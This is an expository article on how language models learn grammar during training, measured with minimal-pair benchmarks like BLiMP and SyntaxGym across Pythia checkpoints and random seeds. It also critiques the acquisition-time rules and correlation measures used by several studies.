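# When language models learn grammar: accuracy across training checkpoints and variation between random seeds

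## Minimal pairs, checkpoints and random seeds

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its weights start as random numbers, and developers train it by adjusting them slightly over many thousands of updates so that it gets better at predicting real text. Nobody writes rules of grammar into the model, but finished models mostly give "The cats annoy Tim" a higher probability than "The cats annoys Tim", so they must have learned the difference during training. Several research groups publish copies of their models saved at many points in training, and anyone can test each copy's grammar and plot the score against time.

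Suppose such a plot shows accuracy on subject-verb agreement rising from 55% in one saved copy to 80% in the next. We can't tell from one training run whether this rise is typical of this kind of model or specific to that run. Another run of the same program on the same text, with different random starting numbers, might make the same gain at the same point in training, much later, more slowly, or (in principle) never.

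A *step* is one update of the weights, and a *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model at a given step. A *run* is one complete training of a model from its starting weights. The *seed* is the number that determines a run's random choices.

### Scoring one pair by hand

Most of the models discussed here learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and each training step shifts the weights so that the tokens that really came next become somewhat more probable. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. The products are tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

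$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

A *minimal pair* consists of two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in one grammatical respect. The example sentences about the cats and Tim come from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the most widely used collection of such pairs. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, with each word counted as one token. They leave out "The", which contributes the same amount to both sentences.

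| Token | Probability, grammatical | Log | Probability, ungrammatical | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| annoy / annoys | 0.0002 | −8.52 | 0.00005 | −9.90 |
| Tim | 0.0004 | −7.82 | 0.0005 | −7.60 |
| full stop | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Sum | | −25.55 | | −26.71 |

The grammatical sentence has the higher sum, so the model gets this pair right. The margin of 1.16 means the grammatical sentence is about 3.2 times as probable as the other. *Accuracy* is the share of pairs the model gets right, and guessing would give 50%.

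The margin itself drops out of the score. A checkpoint that wins by 0.01 earns the same credit as one that wins by 5, and if many pairs sit close to zero, a slight drift in the probabilities can flip a lot of them at once. (How many of the abrupt gains in the literature come from thresholds of this sort is a matter of dispute.)

Words after the verb also affect the score. In the table, "Tim" is slightly more probable after the wrong verb, which reduces the margin. If it had been more than four times as probable after the wrong verb as after the right one, the model would have failed the pair despite giving the right verb a higher probability. Warstadt and colleagues therefore compared full-sentence scoring with two narrower methods. In the one-prefix method, the two sentences share a beginning and only the probability of the critical word counts ("annoy" against "annoys" after "The cats").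 In the two-prefix method, the critical word stays the same and the beginnings differ. Averaged over many pairs, the methods gave similar results, though not always for individual constructions. Transformer-XL, one of the models they tested, did much worse on subject-verb agreement with full sentences than with prefixes. Trajectories from different methods are therefore not quite comparable, at least for a single construction.

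*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses a variant for BLiMP that divides each sentence's log-probability by its number of tokens. The division can change which sentence scores higher only if the two have different numbers of tokens, for example when a model's vocabulary contains "annoy" as one token but splits "annoys" into two.

Some researchers doubt that minimal-pair tests measure grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, review two objections. The first is that people can judge a sentence on its own, so testing models on pairs may hold them to a lower standard than humans. The second is that the probability of a sentence depends mainly on its meaning. Pairing partly answers the second objection, since both sentences mean nearly the same thing. The first seems more serious for claims that a model matches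 human speakers than for comparisons between two checkpoints on identical items.

### BLiMP and SyntaxGym

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, contains 67,000 pairs in 67 sets of 1,000. Each set, or *paradigm*, tests one contrast. Warstadt and colleagues group the paradigms into twelve *phenomena*, which range from agreement between a determiner and its noun ("that chair" against "that chairs") to the licensing of words like "ever", which fits in "The truck hasn't ever tipped over" but not in "The truck has ever tipped over". Some papers count the phenomena differently. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), for instance, gives thirteen for the same 67 paradigms, so averages per phenomenon aren't always comparable between papers. Argument structure has nine paradigms and ellipsis has two, so argument structure has more than four times the weight in the overall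 score.

A script produced the pairs by filling templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. This gives tight control but produces some odd sentences, such as ones in which people run around glaciers. To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues asked twenty people to choose the better sentence in each of five pairs per paradigm. The majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time. Individuals agreed 88.6% of the time, which is the usual human benchmark.

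A known weakness of the templates is that a model with almost no grammatical knowledge can get much of BLiMP right. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, using counts of word sequences in a corpus. Warstadt and colleagues' 5-gram model scored 61.2% overall and above 50% on nine of the twelve phenomena. It reached 85% to 90% on pairs like "that chair" and "that chairs", because the two words are adjacent and the wrong combination is rare in print. When an adjective separated the two words, as in "those lucky guys", accuracy fell to 50–55%.

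In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) estimated that about half of BLiMP's paradigms are uninformative because a model can do fairly well on them using word sequences alone. In four of the six subject-verb paradigms, the subject stands directly before the verb. The other two put a distracting noun in between (an *attractor*, like "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets"), but the true subject is always the first noun, so a model could solve them by making the verb agree with the first noun. The researchers also trained 5-gram models on transcripts of speech to children, and these beat BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on the same transcripts, on roughly a third of the paradigms.

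Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared over 1,400 checkpoints with n-gram models. Early in training, the neural models' probabilities tracked the frequency of single words most closely, then word pairs, then longer and longer sequences. An early rise in accuracy on an adjacent-word paradigm may therefore reflect only word-pair statistics. The attractor paradigms are better evidence of structural learning, because the 5-gram model scored far below 50% on them, as a model does when it consistently follows a wrong rule such as agreeing with the nearest noun. A dip below chance during training can also indicate that a model is following such a rule.

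SyntaxGym, an online platform by Gauthier, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *SyntaxGym*, takes a different approach. Its English tests come from Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, who assembled 34 suites. They measure the *surprisal* of a chosen word or region, $S(w\mid C)=-\log_2 P(w\mid C)$, where $C$ is the preceding text, so an improbable word has high surprisal. Each suite states inequalities that should hold if the model has learned the construction. One suite looks at the word "found" after four versions of the same beginning:

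- A: "The child kicked in the chaos found …"
- B: as A, but with "forgotten" in place of "kicked"
- C: as A, but with "who was" before "kicked"
- D: both changes together

In A, a reader takes "kicked" as the main verb and stumbles at "found". "Forgotten" doesn't allow that misreading, and neither does "who was". A model passes the item only if all three of these hold:

$$S_A>S_B,\qquad S_A>S_C,\qquad S_A-S_B>S_C-S_D$$

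Because most SyntaxGym suites require several inequalities to hold at once, guessing yields only about 25%. Hu and colleagues designed most suites so that a 5-gram model can't beat chance, which addresses BLiMP's main weakness. But a suite typically has 20 to 30 items, so one item changes its score by three to five percentage points, compared with a tenth of a point in a BLiMP paradigm. A ten-point jump between checkpoints may therefore come from two or three items.

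Researchers use BLiMP much more often than SyntaxGym. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles, of which 29 used BLiMP and three used SyntaxGym. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models.) The average BLiMP score across the models in the review was 72%. Every agreement category had a median above 85%, while binding, argument structure, quantifiers and several other categories closer to meaning had medians below 75%. The best model equalled or beat the human benchmark on seven of the eleven categories compared.

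The 72% average represents the small, older kinds of model that researchers can study checkpoint by checkpoint better than it represents the state of the art. The review stops at July 2025, and more than half of the results in its database come from BERT, a 2018 model, and its variants. GPT-2, a 2019 model, already reached 81.5% in the original BLiMP paper.

### The Pythia checkpoints

The family that most of this research relies on is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released through the research group EleutherAI. The original suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights (or *parameters*), and later additions extend it down to 14 million. Each run has 154 checkpoints:

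- step 0, before any training
- ten early steps that double each time: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512
- every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000, which makes 143 more

Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Step 512 therefore comes after about 1.07 billion tokens, step 1,000 after about 2.1 billion, and the last step after about 300 billion.

The Pythia suite has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. The model trains on roughly a billion tokens in that interval, and studying its progress there requires repeating the training. Later intervals are about twice as wide, but this one is awkward because small Pythia models begin to pick up some kinds of agreement within the first thousand steps. A run that scores 55% at step 512 and 80% at step 1,000 might have improved evenly over all 488 steps or jumped within ten of them.

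The gap can also make runs look more alike than they are. If one run makes its gain at step 530 and another at step 980, the gain first appears at step 1,000 in both, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the timing doesn't depend on the seed. Published curves are often even coarser, because testing every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Michaelov and colleagues used 20 of the 154 checkpoints, with none between steps 64,000 and 128,000.

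Models of every size in the original suite train on the same text in the same order. This makes sizes easier to compare, but it means that a jump at the same step in every size could come from something in that stretch of text. Only runs with a different ordering can rule this out.

### What a seed changes

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, supplied such runs. They trained nine more models at each of Pythia's five smallest sizes, which with the originals makes ten runs per size and fifty in all. The new runs keep the architecture, the training settings and the corpus (a 300-billion-token English collection called the Pile). The seed changes the starting weights and the batches of text. The second change goes further than reordering. The training software shuffles whole documents and then packs them end to end into fixed-length sequences, so a new shuffle cuts the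 text in different places and produces sequences that no other run contains.

Since both things change together, we can't tell which one caused a difference between two of these runs. The runs do show how much a result varies when everything an experimenter would normally report stays the same.

Three other model families offer repeated runs with public checkpoints. MultiBERTs (Sellam et al., 2022) has the most runs of a single model. Stanford CRFM (2021) trained two sizes of GPT-2 and saved checkpoints very often. The Parc models (Michaelov et al.) cover three architectures, including Mamba and RWKV, which are alternatives to the transformer. All three architectures use the same six seeds, so they are trained on the same text at the same steps.

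| Family | Models | Runs | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | Pythia at 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters | 10 per size | 154 |
| MultiBERTs | BERT-base, one size | 25 | 28 intermediate ones for 5 runs; final model only for the rest |
| Stanford GPT-2 | GPT-2 at 124M and 355M | 5 per size | over 600 |
| Parc | Pythia 160M, Mamba 130M, RWKV 169M | 6 per architecture | 73 |

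The rows are only partly comparable. BERT fills in blanks using the words on both sides, so the left-to-right sum in the worked example doesn't apply to it directly. Steps also differ in size. A step in the Stanford and Parc runs covers about half a million tokens, a quarter of a Pythia step. A whole Parc run of 4,000 steps uses exactly as many tokens as the first 1,000 steps of Pythia, and it has 73 checkpoints, compared with Pythia's twelve over the same span. Parc is therefore the natural place to look for what happens in Pythia's gap, but it trains on a different corpus and in smaller batches, so the timing may not carry over.

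The Stanford runs contain a good example of why repeats matter. Michaelov and colleagues found that the larger GPT-2 models behaved almost identically across seeds, except that the spread between runs suddenly widened near the end of training. They traced this to one checkpoint, step 256,000 of one run. With only that run to go on, a researcher might have reported a late change in how GPT-2 models behave. (They had already left out another of the larger runs because of a known fault.)

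All four families are small by current standards. The Pythia models with 1 billion or more parameters have a single run each on the standard corpus. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten runs at 7 billion parameters, but its checkpoints aren't public. So outsiders mostly can't check whether a jump in a large model would recur with a different seed.

### Two senses of emergence

Researchers often call an abrupt gain *emergence*, but they use the word in two senses. Emergence over training means that a model improves sharply between two checkpoints of a single run. Emergence across sizes means that larger fully trained models have an ability that smaller ones, trained in separate runs, lack.

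Emergence over training and emergence across model sizes can occur together. Biderman, Schoelkopf and their co-authors tested whether the original Pythia models' accuracy on a task depends on how often the relevant terms appear in the training text. A correlation appeared after step 65,000, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, so it emerged both over training and across sizes. Either kind of emergence could also occur alone, since an ability could arrive abruptly in models of every size, or develop gradually during training but only in the large models.

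Variation between random seeds complicates comparisons across both model sizes and checkpoints. If each size is trained only once, an apparent threshold between two sizes might come from a lucky run at the larger size or an unlucky one at the smaller. Tracking a single run across checkpoints shows when accuracy jumps for only one seed, and other seeds may jump at different times.

Most work on grammar in language models avoids these problems by testing only finished models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is a mistake for the field as a whole. They say that describing a finished model can't explain why training produced it. They want researchers to be able to predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene when a run is going wrong and eventually design training to produce a chosen result. They cite suggestive evidence that the course of training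 holds extra information. In work on memorisation, a model's own intermediate checkpoints predicted what it would finally memorise better than smaller finished models did. Other work found that a smooth curve of overall prediction error can hide sudden improvements in individual skills, which show up only when researchers split the error by type of example.

The proposal is still mostly a research plan. The paper's main example of successful prediction is overall prediction error, which developers can forecast fairly well from model size and computing budget, and it describes progress elsewhere as uneven. An obvious objection is that ten runs take ten times the computation of one.

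Their point about seeds applies directly to grammar scores. Averaging over seeds treats the differences between runs as noise. This is often reasonable, but they cite evidence that, near the threshold of an ability, runs can fall into separate clusters that generalise differently. If five runs score 90% on a construction and five score 50%, the average is 70%, even though none of the ten models scored 70%.

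## The order in which grammar is learned across seeds

The earliest work on repeated runs mostly examined the order in which models learn the constructions of English, rather than when they learn each one. Two studies, from 2021 and 2023, found that different runs of the same model learn them in largely the same order. Both used small models, and the second dates learning with a rule that gives wrong results for constructions a model barely learns. A 2026 study of much larger models had a related problem.

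### Four small GPT-2 models

In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021), Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues trained four copies of a very small, four-layer GPT-2, each from a different seed. The training text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about three billion words in total. They also trained one twelve-layer GPT-2 on the same text and tested checkpoints of all the models on BLiMP.

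For each checkpoint they listed the accuracy on every one of BLiMP's 67 paradigms. They call this list the *performance vector*:

$$pv(L_t)=\big(\mathrm{acc}(L_t,1),\ \mathrm{acc}(L_t,2),\ \dots,\ \mathrm{acc}(L_t,67)\big)$$

Here $L_t$ is model $L$ at time $t$. The study compared two checkpoints by computing the Pearson correlation between their lists of paradigm accuracies, which is 1 when the lists rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Suppose BLiMP had only three paradigms, and one run scored 90%, 70% and 55% on them while another scored 80%, 60% and 45%. The correlation would be exactly 1, even though the second run is ten points lower on every paradigm. The measure therefore compares the relative accuracy of paradigms within each run and ignores the run's overall accuracy.

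The correlation between seeds was zero at step 0, became high within the first 10,000 steps, and stayed high. The models were still poor at predicting text at step 10,000, so the shared profile appeared long before they could do this well.

Larger models learn at a different pace, so Choshen and colleagues compared the four-layer models with the twelve-layer one at checkpoints with matching perplexity instead of at the same training step. (Perplexity measures prediction error. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) At matched perplexity, the correlation between the two sizes was above 0.9, but there was only one run of the larger size.

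The effect of the training text was tested with three more four-layer models, one trained on web pages, one on film subtitles and one on news. Changing the corpus lowered the correlation more than changing the seed did, mostly early in training.

The models also tended to get the same individual sentence pairs right. Choshen and colleagues measured this with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

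$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

The average kappa between the two sizes was 0.83. If two models each got 67% of pairs right, they would agree on about 56% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.83 would mean they agreed on about 92%. Kappa was also fairly high within individual constructions, with the two lowest values between 0.5 and 0.6, which suggests that the pooled figure is not high just because some paradigms are easy for every model and others hard.

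### One dimension of learning

Choshen and colleagues claim that a model's average accuracy largely determines which paradigms it has mastered. They correlated several fixed checkpoints from the twelve-layer model with checkpoints throughout the training of a four-layer model. Each correlation peaked, above 0.9, when the two models had about the same average accuracy, then fell as the four-layer model became more accurate than the fixed checkpoint. Finished models from other groups, with different architectures and training texts, showed the same pattern more weakly, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8.

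Comparisons with 5-gram models and humans suggest that the shared profile is particular to neural language models and doesn't just reflect which BLiMP items are hard. The four-layer GPT-2 was not most similar to the 5-gram models when their average scores matched, and its correlation with them at that point was not high. Human accuracy on the paradigms also correlated with the model's at under 0.5.

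Graichen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review of finished models. Scores on each grammatical phenomenon varied a lot between models, but most of this variation followed the models' overall BLiMP scores, and the models ranked in nearly the same order from one phenomenon to the next.

The correlations may overstate how much of the learning order is shared, because a few paradigms with extreme scores can raise a Pearson correlation even if the order of the rest is only loosely shared. Choshen and colleagues tested a model that uses only word frequencies, and it scored 100% on seven BLiMP paradigms and 0% on eight. The four-layer GPT-2 did well on most of the seven from the start of training and began at 0% on three of the eight. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values, led to similar conclusions. The four-layer models were also weak, with a best average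 of 67%, so whatever order they share covers only the easier part of the benchmark.

A performance vector shows which paradigms have higher accuracy at a given point in training, but it doesn't directly give the order in which they were learned. A paradigm can be ahead because its curve started high. To say that a run learned one construction before another, researchers have to decide when each one counts as learned.

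### Forty-eight runs and ninety-six tests

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, assigned such dates in a much larger set of runs. They trained 48 copies of a twelve-layer GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a 181-megabyte collection of Wikipedia articles. The original GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. The seed set both the starting weights and the order of the data. They tested each run every 100 steps on 96 sets of minimal pairs, which they call probes. Of these, 67 came from BLiMP, 23 came from Zorro, which resembles BLiMP but uses words common in speech to children, and six tests of subject-verb agreement came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests.

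The testing is very fine-grained. With the stated batch of 64 sequences of 128 tokens, each step covers 8,192 tokens, so 256 steps cover as many tokens as one Pythia step. The runs therefore cover a part of training that falls almost entirely between Pythia's first few checkpoints, although on a different corpus.

All 48 runs finished above chance on 64 of the 96 probes. A GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, trained on far more text, finished above chance on 93. Evanson and colleagues worked mainly with the 64 probes. After smoothing each accuracy curve over six checkpoints, they defined the *acquisition time* of a probe in a run as the number of steps the run took to reach 90% of its own final accuracy on that probe. They ranked the probes by acquisition time within each run, correlated the ranks for every pair of runs, and averaged the correlations.

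The average correlation between the ranks in each pair of runs was 0.743. Shuffling the ranks of one run in each pair and recomputing the average 1,000 times always gave a lower value (p < 0.001), so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

The p-value only rules out that the runs share no order at all, whereas the correlation measures how closely their orders agree. If the ranks in two runs have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a correlation of 0.743 means that two probes picked at random come in the same order in both runs about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The runs therefore share a clear tendency, but nearly a quarter of the pairs swap places between one seed and another. Some of these swaps will be measurement noise, particularly between probes that a run learns at almost the same time.

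Evanson and colleagues also asked whether models learn grammar sequentially, with harder constructions starting to improve only after easier ones are learned, or in parallel, with all constructions improving from the start at different rates. They sorted the 64 probes into early, middle and late groups. In all three groups, 95% of the probes were improving within the first 300 steps, though at clearly different rates, so they concluded that learning is parallel.

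Their data better support the weaker conclusion that *accuracy* begins to move in parallel. After 300 steps, or about 2.5 million tokens, a rise in accuracy on a test of relative clauses may reflect little more than word frequency. For example, in the paper, accuracy on items with plural verbs rose sharply at the start and then dropped, while accuracy on items with singular verbs first dropped and then rose, because the models were simply favouring plural verbs.

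### The trouble with 90% of final accuracy

The acquisition-time rule sets its threshold at 90% of a probe's final accuracy, measured from zero rather than from the 50% that guessing scores. If a probe ends at 55%, its threshold is 49.5%, which is below chance, so the rule counts it as acquired at step 0 in a run that is still guessing. The same happens to every probe that ends below 55.6%.

The natural fix is to take 90% of the gain over chance:

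$$\text{threshold}=0.5+0.9\,(\text{final accuracy}-0.5)$$

| Final accuracy | 90% of final accuracy | Share of the gain over chance needed to reach it | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49.5% | none | 54.5% |
| 60% | 54% | 40% | 59% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 70% | 72.5% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 79% | 90.5% |

The third column shows that the problem extends beyond probes near chance. Under the original rule, a probe that ends at 60% counts as acquired after less than half of its eventual gain, while one that ends at 95% must make almost four fifths of its gain. The rule therefore tends to place badly learned probes early in the order and well learned ones late.

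This probably explains why agreement in simple sentences ("Simple") came out as one of the last probes to be learned in the paper, while a test of long-distance questions was among the first. Evanson and colleagues noticed this odd result and suspected the rule, reasoning that noise could push a probe with low final accuracy over its threshold early. Probes with the lowest final accuracy can cross early even without noise.

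It is hard to say how much this affects the 0.743 correlation. Final accuracy on a given probe is presumably similar across seeds, so the rule would put the same badly learned probes early in every run and inflate the correlation. But when a threshold is close to chance, small fluctuations determine when a run crosses it, which would scramble the ranks and lower the correlation. Recomputing the dates with the corrected threshold would show the net effect. The evidence for some shared order doesn't depend on the result, because Choshen and colleagues found a common profile without using acquisition times.

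Earlier studies had made this kind of correction for chance. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) tracked how well models predicted individual words, and counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the chance level to the model's best value. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) applied the same rule to single tokens in context, using five GPT-2 runs with different starting weights and text order. The times at which tokens were learned had an average correlation of 0.84 between runs. Predicting ordinary text only partly involves grammar, but this result suggests that the order of learning remains fairly stable when the rule takes chance into account.

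The corrected rule is still unreliable for a probe that ends just above chance. If the final score is 55%, the threshold is only half a point lower, so ordinary fluctuation between checkpoints can shift the date a lot. If a probe ends below chance, neither rule gives a meaningful date. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports two BLiMP paradigms on which a GPT-2 run finished well below 50%, one of them after first improving. For a paradigm that ends at 20%, the original threshold would be 18%, which a model exceeds by guessing. The corrected threshold would be 23%, which the run reaches as its accuracy falls. Evanson and colleagues excluded such probes from the ranking.

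### The comparison with children

The paper's title question was whether models and children follow similar stages. The data on children came from an earlier study of 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 to 71 months, which recorded the structures each child produced in spontaneous speech at home. Its authors had proposed three stages of syntactic development. Evanson and colleagues found one usable match for each stage, all of them tests of subject-verb agreement in English:

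- in simple sentences
- in questions
- across a relative clause

For this comparison, a probe counted as learned once its accuracy passed 55%, whatever its final level. In 46 of the 48 runs, the models learned the three probes in the same order as children. Agreement in simple sentences was the first of these three, but under the 90% rule it was among the last of all the probes, so when a probe counts as learned depends a good deal on the rule.

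The paper gives the chance level for this result as $(1/3!)^{46}$, or about $1.6\times10^{-36}$. Three probes can come in six orders, so this is the probability that 46 particular runs all hit the right one by luck. The relevant quantity is the probability that at least 46 of 48 runs do so:

$$\sum_{k=46}^{48}\binom{48}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^{k}\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{48-k}\approx 1.3\times10^{-33}$$

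This is about 790 times larger and still absurdly small, so the conclusion that the runs share an order on these probes stands.

The shared order is much weaker evidence that models resemble children. Suppose all 48 runs share an order for a reason unrelated to human development, such as how often each structure occurs in Wikipedia. If that order were a random pick from the six possibilities, it would match the children's with probability one in six. Training another thousand runs wouldn't lower that probability, because there would still be only three probes to order. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that few probes could be matched, and that a child producing a structure is different from a model preferring one of two sentences.

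The models' overall accuracy on the hardest probe, which tests relative clauses, also overstates how well they learned agreement. In congruent items, the noun next to the verb has the same number as the subject, and in incongruent items it has a different number. A model that simply makes the verb agree with the nearest noun does well on congruent items and badly on incongruent ones. On the relative-clause probe, the runs never rose above chance on incongruent items and were above chance overall only because they did so well on congruent ones. In a hypothetical case, 95% on congruent items and 35% on incongruent ones would average 65%, above the 55% threshold.

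For questions, accuracy on incongruent items barely reached chance. Evanson and colleagues still conclude that the models learned the syntax of the first two stages, which seems generous for the second. The finished 774-million-parameter GPT-2 scored above 75% on the incongruent items, so small training data is a likely reason for the failure. (How attractors affect accuracy over the course of training is a larger subject, with better evidence from the Pythia runs.)

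### Frequency or complexity

If models trained from different seeds learn grammar in much the same order, something common to all the runs must produce that order. Evanson and colleagues suggest two possible causes, and both could apply. Simple structures are more common in text, so a model trains on more examples of them. They may also be easier to represent, regardless of frequency. An experiment that keeps the natural frequencies can't separate the two causes.

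Choshen and colleagues found that neither the length nor the grammatical depth of the test sentences predicted well which paradigms were hard for the model, although depth became a better predictor later in training. This is some evidence against the crudest version of the idea that complexity determines difficulty. Both measures are rough, though, because they describe a whole sentence, while a paradigm may depend on two words in it.

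The most direct evidence for the frequency account comes from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), which compared embedded questions ("I know what she bought") with pseudo-clefts ("What she bought was a car"). Embedded questions are about 15 times more common in a reference corpus of English. The study measured how strongly particular internal components of a model affected its predictions on each construction. These effects were close to their final level by step 4,000 for embedded questions, but were still below it at step 10,000 for pseudo-clefts. The frequency account predicts this order, and the two constructions ended up relying on a shared mechanism. But two constructions can differ in many ways besides frequency. A firmer test would change how often a construction appears in the training text and see whether the model learns it earlier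 or later.

### Order in larger models

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) studies the order of learning in ten models of up to 13 billion parameters: four from the OLMo family, four Pythia sizes, and Amber and Crystal from the LLM360 project. Their training texts differ considerably, and Crystal's contains a lot of computer code. The paper's *Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis* is that models acquire skills in a stable order and learn composite skills after the simpler skills they are built from.

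The test used 91 tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. Across all 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which they learned the tasks averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models learned copying first and multi-step reasoning late. The combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 comparisons, and before both in only three.

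Liu and colleagues also found that tasks with similar internal representations have similar learning curves. They could predict the curve of a held-out combined task from the curves of related tasks, explaining on average 68% to 84% of its variance, depending on the model.

The high correlations depend on the fixed threshold. When they instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a set share of its own best performance, as Evanson and colleagues had done, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and to 0.08 for one pair of models. They explain that a weak model may reach 80% of a very low maximum early on without being able to do the task usefully. This seems right, and it suggests that this rule gave a higher figure in the 48 GPT-2 runs because runs that differ only in their seed tend to end at similar levels, while a small Pythia and a large OLMo don't.

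Fixed thresholds also introduce bias. Liu and colleagues placed all the tasks that a model never mastered in a single group at the end of its order. If several models fail the same hard tasks, those tasks come last in each ranking and raise the correlation. Part of the 0.81 correlation may therefore reflect which tasks are hard rather than the order in which models learn the rest.

The study provides only indirect evidence about grammar. Most of its tasks are nothing like minimal pairs, and in the few that involve word forms, the model has to produce an answer. It also used only about 20 checkpoints per model, usually tens of billions of tokens apart. *CxMP* (2026) found that OLMo-2 models reach about 80% on BLiMP after some 50 billion tokens and gain only a point or two afterwards, though they take longer to learn what particular constructions mean. Most of the learning that BLiMP measures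 would therefore fall within the first few checkpoints, which are too few to show the order in which 67 paradigms are learned.

The study also does not compare seeds, since each model has a single run. But an OLMo model and a Pythia model differ in their random choices as well as in their data, size and architecture. If the order in which models learn the tasks stays mostly the same despite all these differences, changing the seed alone is unlikely to alter it much, at least for tasks like these. Michaelov and colleagues found similar consistency in word prediction generally. In their small Parc models, the probabilities that any two runs assigned to words correlated at 0.93 or higher at every checkpoint from step 80 on, even between different architectures.

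### The same order on different dates

Two seeds can learn constructions in the same order but at different times. If one run learns three paradigms at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, and another learns the same three at steps 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, their rank correlation is 1, even though the second run takes three times as many steps to learn each one.

The one-dimensional picture from Choshen and colleagues gives a way to think about this. Write $s_r(t)$ for the overall progress of run $r$ at step $t$, say its average accuracy. If average accuracy really determines which paradigms a run has mastered, then its accuracy on paradigm $p$ is roughly

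$$\mathrm{acc}_{r,p}(t)\approx g_p\big(s_r(t)\big)$$

where the curve $g_p$ is the same for every run. The curves $g_p$ fix the order. The date depends on $s_r$, that is, on how fast the run moves along the common path, and the seed could change that speed without changing the path. In this picture, a run that is late on one paradigm should be late on the others too.

The picture of a shared path can't be exactly right, since a perfectly shared path would give a rank correlation of 1 and Evanson and colleagues found 0.743. Either the dates are noisy or the runs that learn early differ from one paradigm to another. Even a very high correlation wouldn't rule out the second possibility. If runs acquire one paradigm around step 1,000 and another around step 20,000, each date could move by a factor of three in either direction without changing their order.

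These studies mostly use methods that discard information about when in training each run learned something. Ranks remove it completely. Matching checkpoints by perplexity also removes it, because it lines up a slow run with a fast one before comparing them. Choshen and colleagues did compare their four seeds at equal steps, but the correlation between performance vectors is unaffected by a lag that applies equally to all paradigms. Similarly, the correlation of 0.84 that Chang and colleagues found wouldn't change if one run took twice as long to learn every token, because they measured acquisition on a logarithmic scale. Their results do offer one hint that timing is less reproducible than the outcome, since a token's final surprisal correlated at 0.98 between runs, compared with 0.84 for when it was acquired.

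*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives direct evidence that the date at which a model learns a task varies between seeds. It uses the ten Pythia seeds at each of the smaller sizes. Each task is a single prompt with one correct next token, and a run's date is the first checkpoint at which that token is the model's top choice. This criterion is sensitive, because one lucky checkpoint is enough to set the date. Seeds learned to continue a repeated sequence at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. All ten runs learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some runs at smaller sizes never did.

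## Learning curves for individual constructions

Ranks and acquisition times reduce a learning curve to a single number. This works if accuracy rises once and stays up, but on many constructions it doesn't. In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) plotted a curve for each of the 67 BLiMP paradigms in each of ten models. In about a quarter of the 670 curves, accuracy fell during training, dipped without fully recovering, or never settled.

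### Nine curve shapes

Bunzeck and Zarrieß trained four of the ten models themselves. These are very small versions of Llama, Meta's transformer design, trained on 10 or 100 million tokens of the BabyLM corpus, which contains speech to children, adult conversation, film dialogue, books and Wikipedia. The other six are Pythia models. Each model has 19 checkpoints, ten from the first 10% of training and nine from the rest.

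| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Final BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-type | 3.0M | 10M | 64% |
| Llama-type | 3.0M | 100M | 67% |
| Llama-type | 11.4M | 10M | 67% |
| Llama-type | 11.4M | 100M | 71% |
| Pythia | 14M | 300B | 65% |
| Pythia | 70M | 300B | 75% |
| Pythia | 160M | 300B | 79% |
| Pythia | 410M, 1B and 1.4B | 300B | 82% each |

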